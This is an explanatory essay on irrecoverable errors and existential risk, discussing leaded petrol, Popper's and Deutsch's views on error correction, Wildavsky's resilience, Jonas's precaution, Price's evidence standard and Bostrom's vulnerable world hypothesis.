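# Irrecoverable errors and whether error correction presupposes surviving one's mistakes

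## What makes an error irrecoverable

An irrecoverable error is one that destroys or permanently disables the people who would have to correct it. Correcting an error means noticing that an idea, policy or action is mistaken and replacing it with a better one. Laboratories, courts of appeal and elections depend on this process, and the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch built their accounts of human progress around it. Philosophers and students of risk disagree about how far irrecoverable errors limit what a society can achieve by trial and error. The problem became a practical one only in the middle of the twentieth century, when people first built weapons that might end civilization.

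Leaded petrol was a recoverable error, though a very bad one. In the early 1920s General Motors had a new engine that knocked because the petrol ignited too soon, and the company's chief chemist found that a lead compound cured the fault. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about street-level lead dust in 1922, and a dozen or so workers died making the additive soon afterwards. The companies went on selling it, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead. Then independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. Governments began to phase the additive out, and the lead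 in children's blood fell quickly. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021. The worldwide ban prevents an estimated 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme.

The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, could have been a different kind of mistake. Some people feared that the explosion would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because risk depends on what people know when they act, and in 1945 they could not fully rule out such a reaction. If the fear had been correct, nobody would have survived to study the harm and campaign for a ban.

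### What correction needs

A mistake can be corrected only if somebody notices it, somebody survives it, the survivors have enough knowledge and freedom to fix it, and they act in time.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out two conditions that David Collingridge, writing around 1980, named for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know about the harm, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid it. Both conditions assume that people will still be there to learn of the harm and act on it, which is a fair assumption for cars and pesticides.

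People can take decades to notice an error. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told a government conference in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed the danger. He was right, and the American and European phase-outs came between fifty and seventy years later. Even then, the poisoning was only part of the reason. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided in the 1970s that lead had to be removed because it clogged cars' catalytic converters. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) say it took about twenty-five years to gather persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT. They add that Americans were using more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially, too many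 to monitor closely.

In these cases people noticed late, but they may also never notice. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, describes such a case in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms with good reason to hope that it will win within its members' lifetimes. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. Everyone else can see that things have gone wrong, but they may never find out that nobody can now put them right.

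Extinction leaves no one to notice the error. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. A person who had dismissed the danger would also never learn of the mistake. Experience is harder to rely on too, because a society looking back over its own record will find no instance of its own extinction, however close it has come.

People may also survive without the means to correct anything. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small remnant of humanity might live at subsistence level and lose the knowledge an advanced society depends on. Under a dictatorship, people may still have the knowledge but not be free to use it. The history of leaded petrol is a mild example. For decades, industry and the researchers it paid were the main source of information on it. Soon after Henderson refused to join an investigation funded by General Motors,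 he lost his long-standing contract with the US Bureau of Mines. Fifty years later, the lead industry called the work of two of its critics, Clair Patterson and Herbert Needleman, fraudulent. The critics eventually won because the industry controlled only part of science and only some officials. A government with lasting control of both might never have had to give way.

Acting in time is difficult because Collingridge's two conditions, knowledge of the harm and the power to change the technology, often don't hold at the same time. People can easily change a new technology but don't know what needs changing, and by the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose makers could have altered almost anything about it in 1908 but could not have foreseen smog. Such delays cost money and kill people, but correction usually remains possible.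 *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the same dilemma, describes the normal pattern in pollution law, in which regulators clean up cars after millions of dirty ones are already on the road. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a harder case in a passage on climate change quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. People alive now might make a much later disaster almost certain. On Ord's view, the catastrophe could then date from the present, when humanity loses its chance to prevent the outcome, even if the worst suffering is generations away.

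### Irreversible and irrecoverable

An irreversible change cannot be undone, though the people it affects may still learn from it and go on. A society that drives a species to extinction cannot restore it, but the society can recover by working out what killed the species and protecting the next one at risk.

Leaded petrol is another example. Needleman and Gee report that lead's effects on children are mostly permanent and largely untreatable, and that soils and sediments still hold high concentrations of it. Banning leaded petrol did not undo the harm to those children, but the policy was still correctable because plenty of people remained who could change it.

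Irreversibility concerns the effects of a mistake, while irrecoverability concerns the condition of the people left to deal with them, so anyone who calls an error irrecoverable has to say for which people. Bostrom calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover from it or at least cope with it, and "terminal" if it annihilates or permanently cripples them. He also sorts both kinds by the size of the group at risk. A genocide that wipes out a people is terminal for that people but endurable for humanity. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be endurable globally but terminal for many of those it persecuted. Bostrom adds that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

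The line between irreversible and irrecoverable losses is not perfectly sharp, because an irreversible loss brings a society closer to an irrecoverable one if it removes something that correction depends on. Morone and Woodhouse mention the extinction of a species that an important food chain depends on, and a society that cannot feed itself would have little capacity to correct its other errors. Lead did a little of this damage directly by harming the brains of the generation that would have to deal with it. UNEP cites studies that estimate the loss at five to ten IQ points. This was far too little to stop the phase-out, but a poison with stronger effects that were as slow to appear might have stopped it.

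### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom gave an early definition in 2002, and Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides the idea into three forms: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord describes all three as humanity getting "locked into" a bad future. From here on, lock-in has a narrower meaning: a state of society that the people living in it can no longer change, of which Ord's dystopia is a terrible example.

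A collapse or a tyranny can be classed with extinction even though millions of people might live through it. Bostrom draws a comparison with terminal outcomes for one person, such as death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. The injured person and the prisoner are alive, but they have lost most of what they might have done with their lives. Greaves gives a reason based on value. Most of the harm in any existential catastrophe, including extinction, lies in its effect on the whole of the future, so a permanent tyranny can do damage on the same scale without killing everyone. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be so bad, for instance because they care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Greaves points out that even they are likely to want the concept of existential catastrophe for cases like the tyranny. For error correction, such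 outcomes belong with extinction because people can survive a mistake and still be unable to correct it.

Much depends on the word "permanent". A collapse that people rebuild from is not an existential catastrophe, however many it kills, and how readily societies rebuild is a matter for evidence. People in the middle of a disaster may be unable to tell which kind they are in. If only the eventual outcome decides whether an event was an existential catastrophe, Greaves notes, nobody can be certain at the time, because even a regime that looks eternal has some chance of falling. She still thinks a definition by outcome reasonable. Her worry about it is a different one: helping somebody across the road might, by a route that nobody could predict, bring about a permanent tyranny a century later, and it seems a little strange to call the help a catastrophe. That worry leads her to a definition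 in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves says that 90 per cent would do for α, and that 50 per cent would be reasonable too. In words, the event has to destroy a large part of what extinction would destroy.

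The secret dictatorship shows why the "if" in the formula needs careful interpretation. If the resistance discovered that the regime was permanent, the usual way of updating probabilities would lower the expected value enough for the discovery itself to count as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would cause, and it would not cause the lock-in, which already existed. On this reading, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, whether or not anyone outside their circle ever learned that the regime was permanent.

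Existential catastrophes and irrecoverable errors overlap but are not the same. If an asteroid had killed everyone in the Middle Ages, it would have been an existential catastrophe but not the result of anyone's mistake. A lock-in need not be a dystopia. People might live comfortably in a society they could no longer change, but they would be unable to correct any mistake built into its arrangements.

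### The strong and the weak form of the question

The claim that error correction presupposes surviving one's mistakes has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that error correction offers no help against a fatal mistake. The weak version is only that a fatal mistake can't be corrected after it is made. People might still find the mistake while it is just a plan, and drop it.

Bostrom rejects as unworkable a reactive approach in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. He recommends foresight and preventive action instead, which would make no sense if the strong form were true, even though his sentence "There is no opportunity to learn from errors" sounds like the strong form.

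Whether the strong form holds depends largely on what counts as the error. If the error in 1945 would have been the explosion, the strong form is close to a truism, since nobody could correct anything after the atmosphere had burned. If the error would have been the belief that the explosion was safe, somebody could have found it beforehand with pencil and paper. Error correction covers ideas as well as actions, so the strong form is not true by definition. It would need a further argument that people can discover some mistaken ideas only by acting on them.

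The weak form is only somewhat more hopeful. People found the mistake in leaded petrol before most of the harm was done, but society still waited for the harm before acting. Morone and Woodhouse found more encouraging evidence when they studied how the United States had handled five technological risks, among them nuclear power and recombinant DNA. They found that regulators often tested for dangers in advance and sometimes planned for the worst case, and that no catastrophe had followed in the United States. They allow that luck might explain the record, or that some of the damage had yet to appear.

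People also need foresight to decide where to be cautious. Collingridge distrusted prediction and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix easily. Croy objects that this advice also relies on prediction, because nobody can decide how much to give up for easy correction without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. The objection is stronger for fatal errors, because giving up too little even once may be enough to cause one. Most of the dispute over open-ended error correction lies between the strong and weak forms, and concerns how many fatal mistakes people can recognize before they make them.

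## The case for relying on open-ended error correction

Some philosophers and political scientists think a society's best protection is the ability to find its mistakes and fix them quickly. They accept that mistakes can be terrible, but hold that nobody can tell beforehand which dangers will turn out to be real or what people will need to know to meet them. They think a society that tries to rule out error in advance usually ends up poorer and less safe.

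### Popper's small steps

Karl Popper gave this view its modern form. His *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) describes its essays as variations on one theme, "the thesis that we can learn from our mistakes". He thought nobody can prove a scientific theory, however many observations agree with it. Scientists make guesses, criticize them by argument and experiment, and drop the ones that fail. The surviving guesses are still guesses, but they are better than the ones they replaced. On this view, scientists cannot learn without risking being wrong.

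Popper applied the same idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*. The rise of fascism and the Second World War prompted him to begin both, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, which he called utopian social engineering. He proposed piecemeal social engineering instead, in which reformers change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools, compare the results with what they expected, and adjust.

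Popper distrusted larger reforms for several reasons. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A grand plan also takes so long that its aims may no longer appeal to the people who have to live with it. And it upsets many people, whose complaints the planners must ignore to finish, even though those complaints are the best evidence of what has gone wrong. Popper similarly valued democracy because it lets people remove a bad government without bloodshed. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) opens a chapter on piecemeal engineering with his advice that people should stop posing as prophets and learn "to look out for our mistakes".

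### Why nobody can predict future knowledge

Popper had a general argument against the prophets. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he set it out in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
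4. So there can be no science of history that forecasts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So thinkers who search for laws of historical destiny have set themselves an impossible task.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anyone who could describe today exactly what physicists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery. Popper thought this also held for calculating machines, since no predictor can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

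Deutsch, a follower of Popper, illustrates the point with energy. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that a forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that they could produce energy with it. If somebody had told the forecaster about nuclear power, the sensible forecast would have been that it would replace much of the world's fossil fuel by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. That forecast would have failed too, because nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

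In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch also argued that any fixed list of permitted subjects will sooner or later exclude the solution to some problem. If people in 1900 had limited their search for sources of electricity to the subjects that seemed relevant, he said, they would have left out the uranium atom and never found nuclear power.

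The argument is compatible with many kinds of prediction. Popper accepted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and ruled out only those that depend on what people have yet to learn. Deutsch is willing to predict the orbit of Mars, with the caveat that people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. People can also sometimes foresee a discovery without knowing its details. Deutsch guesses that, even without the Second World War, the secret that nuclear weapons were possible would have got out by 2023.

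If nobody can predict what scientists will discover, nobody can list the coming dangers and forbid them one by one. For the same reason, nobody can promise that every discovery will be survivable. To argue from unpredictability to confidence in error correction, a follower of Popper has to add the premise that new knowledge protects people more than it endangers them.

### Deutsch on knowledge as protection

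In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, quotes his reason for the second claim. Suppose no technology could ever bring about some physical change, whatever people knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Such regularities have explanations, and this one's would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Deutsch concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, including the extinction of the dinosaurs, which did not know how to build a space programme.

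If the argument is sound, a remedy for any ordinary disaster can be found, but people may not find it in time, as the extinction of the dinosaurs illustrates. Deutsch's optimism is about what people can achieve, and he accepts that they may fail. Talking to Pinker about hostile states with terrible weapons, he said that people would eventually have to solve the problem of spreading the Enlightenment to them, "otherwise we're doomed". He also told Nautilus, in *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2015), that "error is unavoidable in the growth of knowledge".

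Deutsch argues that fundamental knowledge, such as basic physics, protects people from dangers nobody has thought of better than research aimed at a particular purpose does. Astronomers now use the laws of motion to work out whether an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, though the laws were not discovered for that purpose. Deutsch says that people ridiculed asteroid defence some twenty years before he spoke, and that a rudimentary detection system has since come into use. He thinks it would still miss an object coming from an unexpected direction. He wants people to start now on acquiring the knowledge to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, because they may not have time once they see the object coming.

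Deutsch also argues that it is no safer to stop making discoveries. By his count, at least six or eight human species could create explanatory knowledge, and all but one are extinct. *Homo sapiens* nearly died out at least once. Every civilization before the present technological one also ended, the longest-lived after about four thousand years. Deutsch thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, whereas "not a single civilisation was destroyed through creating too much scientific knowledge". He concludes that people should make discoveries faster.

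### Testing the historical claim

Deutsch's list of dead civilizations depends on what counts as the death of a civilization, as he partly admits. Roman government in western Europe collapsed in the fifth century, but the eastern half of the empire lasted for another thousand years, and Roman law and the Latin language outlived both. Still, many societies did end badly, and epidemics and failed harvests killed enormous numbers of people who could have lived if they had known more. This part of his case is strong, because anyone who proposes to stop discovery has to explain how people would deal with such dangers.

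The claim about too much science is weaker. Deutsch says in the same interview that nearly all past civilizations stayed much the same until nature or other humans destroyed them. Those humans often had the help of superior knowledge. The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec empire in 1521 had steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. They also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox caused much of the death. The case is consistent with Deutsch's sentence, because the Aztecs' own science didn't destroy them, but it shows that one group's knowledge can help to destroy another group's civilization. Spain was an ocean away from the society it ruined and survived, but in a war that ruined the whole world, the side with the better weapons might not survive.

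The claim that more knowledge would have saved the dead is also true of any collapse, if all evils come from a lack of knowledge, as Deutsch holds. If a civilization blew itself up with a weapon it had just invented, Deutsch could still say that its people died because they did not know how to defend themselves or keep the peace. He would be right in a sense, but that would not reassure the next civilization about to invent the weapon. So we cannot settle whether some knowledge is dangerous to acquire just by listing societies that died of ignorance.

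The historical record also provides little evidence about technologies that did not yet exist. None of these societies destroyed itself with advanced science, but no Roman or Aztec could have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus. The relevant record begins in 1945 and covers one global civilization. If that civilization had destroyed itself, no historians would have been left to record it.

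Deutsch's own philosophy should make him cautious about the historical tally, because like Popper he rejects the idea that people can infer the future from repeated past experience. He told Walker that frequencies usually mislead, "especially when something important depends on it". He offers the tally mainly to people who do reason from past frequencies, and says that even by their standard discovery should speed up. His main argument therefore has to be the explanation that general knowledge equips people against surprises. That explanation is plausible for plagues and asteroids, but for weapons it depends on whether the defenders learn fast enough. Deutsch thinks many more people can work on countermeasures than on ways to destroy civilization, but that too few of them are doing so, for example against artificial pandemics. He told Pinker that nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment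 countries have provided "decades of leeway", while the cost of making such weapons keeps falling. He even allowed that there might be a case for pausing research that makes viruses more dangerous, though he doubted that bad actors would obey.

### Wildavsky on safety through trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, came to a similar view by studying how governments regulate risk. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he calls anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. One source of resilience is a medical industry that can invent new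 drugs for new diseases.

Wildavsky's main target was a policy he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. People often need the trial to find out whether the thing is harmful, so the policy requires knowledge they can't yet have. They also lose the benefits they would have discovered. He thought safety and danger usually come mixed in the same object. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, which he described to Michael Phillips, in *Aaron Wildavsky*, as a very weak cause of cancer. A regulator who refused to allow any carcinogen would have to ban chlorination, and people would fall ill from the germs that chlorine kills.

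Another drawback of anticipation is that many of the evils people predict never arrive. Guarding against all of them uses up money and skill that a society could have kept for the ones that do. Wildavsky used AIDS as an example of the opposite case, a disaster nobody had foreseen. Nobody could have prepared a remedy, but having biologists and a lively biotechnology industry already in place was a great advantage. This is close to Deutsch's point about fundamental knowledge, though Wildavsky adds wealth, communications and anything else that people can turn to a new use.

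He thought that richer societies were safer for this reason, and compared two earthquakes as evidence. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes him as saying that the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed tens of thousands. Most estimates for Managua are nearer ten thousand or below, which is still far more than in Los Angeles. But the comparison is doubtful evidence for resilience over anticipation. Los Angeles had money for hospitals and rescue crews, but California had also required builders to allow for earthquakes since the 1930s, a form of anticipation learned from earlier earthquakes.

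In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, the sociologist James Short (1990) accepts that people must take some risks to gain long-term safety. But he disputes Wildavsky's argument that, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently detected, and that public health improved partly because governments monitored it closely, which is a form of anticipation. He adds that damage to the biosphere has built up over centuries and may be nearing a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. If it is, decades of improving health statistics would not reveal the danger.

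### The case of Three Mile Island

Wildavsky had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" when, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Four days later he wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to argue that the article's thesis still held.

Wildavsky (1979) said in *Trial Without Error* that no technology could meet a standard of no errors. The steam engine would certainly have failed it. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because engineers find and fix the faults that appear in use. A country that stops after the first generation suffers from the early mistakes and never gets the safer machines that could have come from them. He also thought nuclear power should be compared with whatever people would use instead over the next decade, rather than judged by itself, and that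 expensive alternatives would hurt the poor, including their health.

He thought a resilient energy supply needed a variety of sources, not just reactors, so that if one failed, the others would keep working. Solar power was attractive because it was small in scale and needed no central coordination, but a change in climate might reduce its output, and it might not meet a long period of high demand. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry, and he expected it to lose out to its rivals if it proved more dangerous at a similar cost.

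Events gave him some support. American nuclear companies set up an institute to share operating lessons before the end of the year, the kind of learning he had in mind. But they could learn with so little harm because most of the radioactive material had stayed inside the containment building. Engineers had included the building in case a reactor failed, before any American power station had suffered such an accident. Anticipation kept the error at Three Mile Island small, and the industry could then learn by trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse found the same habit of planning for the worst in their study of American regulation.

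### Errors too large to learn from

Wildavsky did make exceptions for catastrophe. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread through the whole system. They say people in such a society would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The letter on Three Mile Island proposes guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience.

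By 1988 he had restated the exception, holding that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and can act on that knowledge. In the interview with Phillips he added that the remedy must not be worse than the disease, and he applied this to genetically engineered organisms. He said that even the harshest critics agreed an accident was unlikely and worried only that it could be bad if it happened. He thought it foolish to give up large medical and agricultural benefits to avoid such an unlikely danger.

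Wildavsky's 1978 exception depended on how bad an error would be, while his later one depends on how much people know about it. The two can conflict. Suppose people have reason to fear a disaster from which nobody would recover, but cannot say when or how it would come. Under the later rule, they don't know enough to anticipate it, so they should rely on resilience. But resilience means coping with a danger after it has appeared, and nobody would be left to cope. Wildavsky's later advice works well when the unknown harm is limited, but for an irrecoverable error he would need to return to his 1978 rule.

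His theory of safety also assumes that errors strike only part of a system at a time. Under his rule of sacrifice, the parts must take risks and sometimes fail so that the whole can adapt. Companies go bankrupt, and others in the economy learn from them. He knew that this depends on failures staying separate. Short quotes his remark that spare parts and rival firms provide protection only if one can fail without bringing down its backups. He also wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses". A war or an epidemic that reached everyone would meet neither condition.

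Popper had already set a similar limit in his politics. He preferred piecemeal reform partly because, when a single institution goes wrong, the damage is not very great and not very hard to repair. He wanted scientists to be bold in their theories, since a theory can be discarded without harming its author, but he wanted governments to act in steps they could reverse. A Popperian can therefore oppose a reckless experiment without giving up any of Popper's principles.

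Deutsch relies less on small steps. He told Pinker that "small amounts of progress always run into a dead end", and he wants more of the fundamental discoveries whose consequences nobody can foresee. He also wants people to keep the means of correcting errors, whatever else they change. But a small step in a laboratory may have very large consequences outside it. In 1938 two chemists in Berlin found traces of barium in a sample of uranium, the first sign that the atom could split, and less than seven years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Popper's reformer can limit a new insurance scheme to one province and see what happens, but a physicist who publishes a result cannot control what other people do with it in this way. The physicist has to judge by theory, before there is any experience to go on, whether the step is a small one.

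## The case that some discoveries could end civilization

Wildavsky expected a society that copes with many small errors to become better at coping in general. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that this skill does not carry over to dangers that threaten humanity as a whole. Wild animals, hostile tribes, poisonous food, earthquakes, car crashes and influenza have harmed people many times, and trial and error has shaped the attitudes and institutions people use to deal with them. Nobody has had any practice with human extinction, so people find it hard to fear it in proportion to the danger. Even those who understand the danger may do too little, because everyone benefits when somebody lowers the risk of extinction, whether or not they contributed. Markets are therefore likely to provide too little protection.

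Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* restates the difficulty using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of learning to learn. A person or animal first solves particular problems by trial and error, and then forms habits for dealing with whole classes of problems. To deal with existential risk, people need such habits without the trials that normally produce them.

Burton also objects that the firm line between terminal and endurable catastrophes encourages people to see each catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Most would come at the end of a long process, which people would have to interrupt. Trial and error can therefore help more than Bostrom's argument suggests. A nuclear war might be fatal, but people can survive an arms race, a false alarm or a diplomatic crisis and learn from it. Bostrom makes a similar concession in a footnote, where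 he says that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a very large one. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily work out what was good for them, and that their actions did not reach far. He thought modern technology had made the last assumption false, because people could now damage the conditions of life for generations not yet born. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he concluded that people were responsible for such damage.

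Jonas therefore proposed a new rule, that people must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, 2004). *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a blunter version, that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas accepted that human action always involves some wager, but he wanted a bad forecast to count for more than a good one. He called his method a "heuristics of fear". People notice the value of a thing when they might lose it, so imagining the loss helps them see what they should protect. According to Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014), scholars generally agree that Jonas's book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that people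 should guard against serious harm before they have full proof of it.

Jonas's rule gives a clear answer when one option is safe. When every option carries some chance of ending humanity, the rule forbids them all, but people still have to choose. Refusing a new technology can also carry that risk, as Deutsch's example of asteroid defence shows.

The words "essence" and "genuine" also make the rule broader than a ban on risking extinction. A permanent tyranny would break it even if everybody survived, so the rule applies to drastic protective measures as well as to the dangers that prompt them. Jonas wondered whether halting an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny or a Platonic "noble lie", and critics have called him an authoritarian for it. Dinneen defends him by reading those passages as exercises in the heuristics of fear, meant to alarm readers into changing their habits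 while they could still do so freely.

### Price on how much evidence is enough

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers a rule for comparing risks: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this rule. An emergency department admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because a missed heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. He concludes that in a dispute over a catastrophic risk, whoever wants to dismiss the risk needs far stronger evidence than whoever wants to keep studying it.

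Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned in January 1986 that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price suggests a better standard is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He treats even that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

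If we judge risks by expected deaths, a 1 in 100 chance of killing seven people is equivalent to about a 1 in 114 billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive, since the expected loss in each case is 0.07 lives. Nobody could show that any important new technology was that safe.

Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price calls the objection reasonable and says that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to advanced AI, the case he was writing about, because estimates of the probability of disaster there are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI, but the general rule still has no minimum probability. The rule is easier to defend if it governs what people investigate rather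 than what they forbid, because an investigation is usually much less burdensome than a ban.

Under Price's rule, Wildavsky could not have set aside the danger from genetically engineered organisms just because an accident was unlikely. Someone would first have had to say how unlikely an accident was and how bad it could be.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the kinds of discovery that could do damage on this scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, though he admits that the comparison has important limits. White balls are beneficial ideas, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Neither Bostrom nor Deutsch finds a civilization that its own inventions have destroyed.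 Bostrom attributes this to luck, while Deutsch takes it as evidence that knowledge protects.

The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a world that has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world order with three features:

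1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
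3. People have diverse motives. Many individuals and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the people now alive is about 1.2 billion, which as a share of humanity is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold there because he wanted to know when a danger would justify measures that people have good reason to dislike. He thought that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could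 prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The threshold is far below extinction. An event that only just met it would leave 85 per cent of people alive, and they could work out what had gone wrong and change it. So a person could accept the hypothesis and still believe that civilization will always be able to recover from its errors. Bostrom also describes a separate existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the ordinary hypothesis supports this one less strongly, because a technology that makes it easy to kill a billion people may not make it easy to kill everyone, or to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

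The two versions differ less when a danger persists. Bostrom says that a vulnerability opens when people discover the dangerous technology, and closes when they can afford a defence against it or lose the ability to use it. If no defence is possible and people keep the ability, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The survivors of one disaster might then understand exactly what caused it and still be unable to prevent the next.

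### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

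Szilard would have wanted to keep the secret, and in reality he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions. But few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have let more people know the secret. Secrecy also gets harder as more people know. If 500 physicists worked out the secret and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent.

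Bostrom then supposes that President Roosevelt managed to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities would close their physics departments, and the dismissed researchers would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Once the secret was out, governments would have to try to remove the ingredients. They could not do without metal, but they might ban glass and seize batteries. By the time they had the political support, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities. To enforce the ban, governments might resort to paid informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot.

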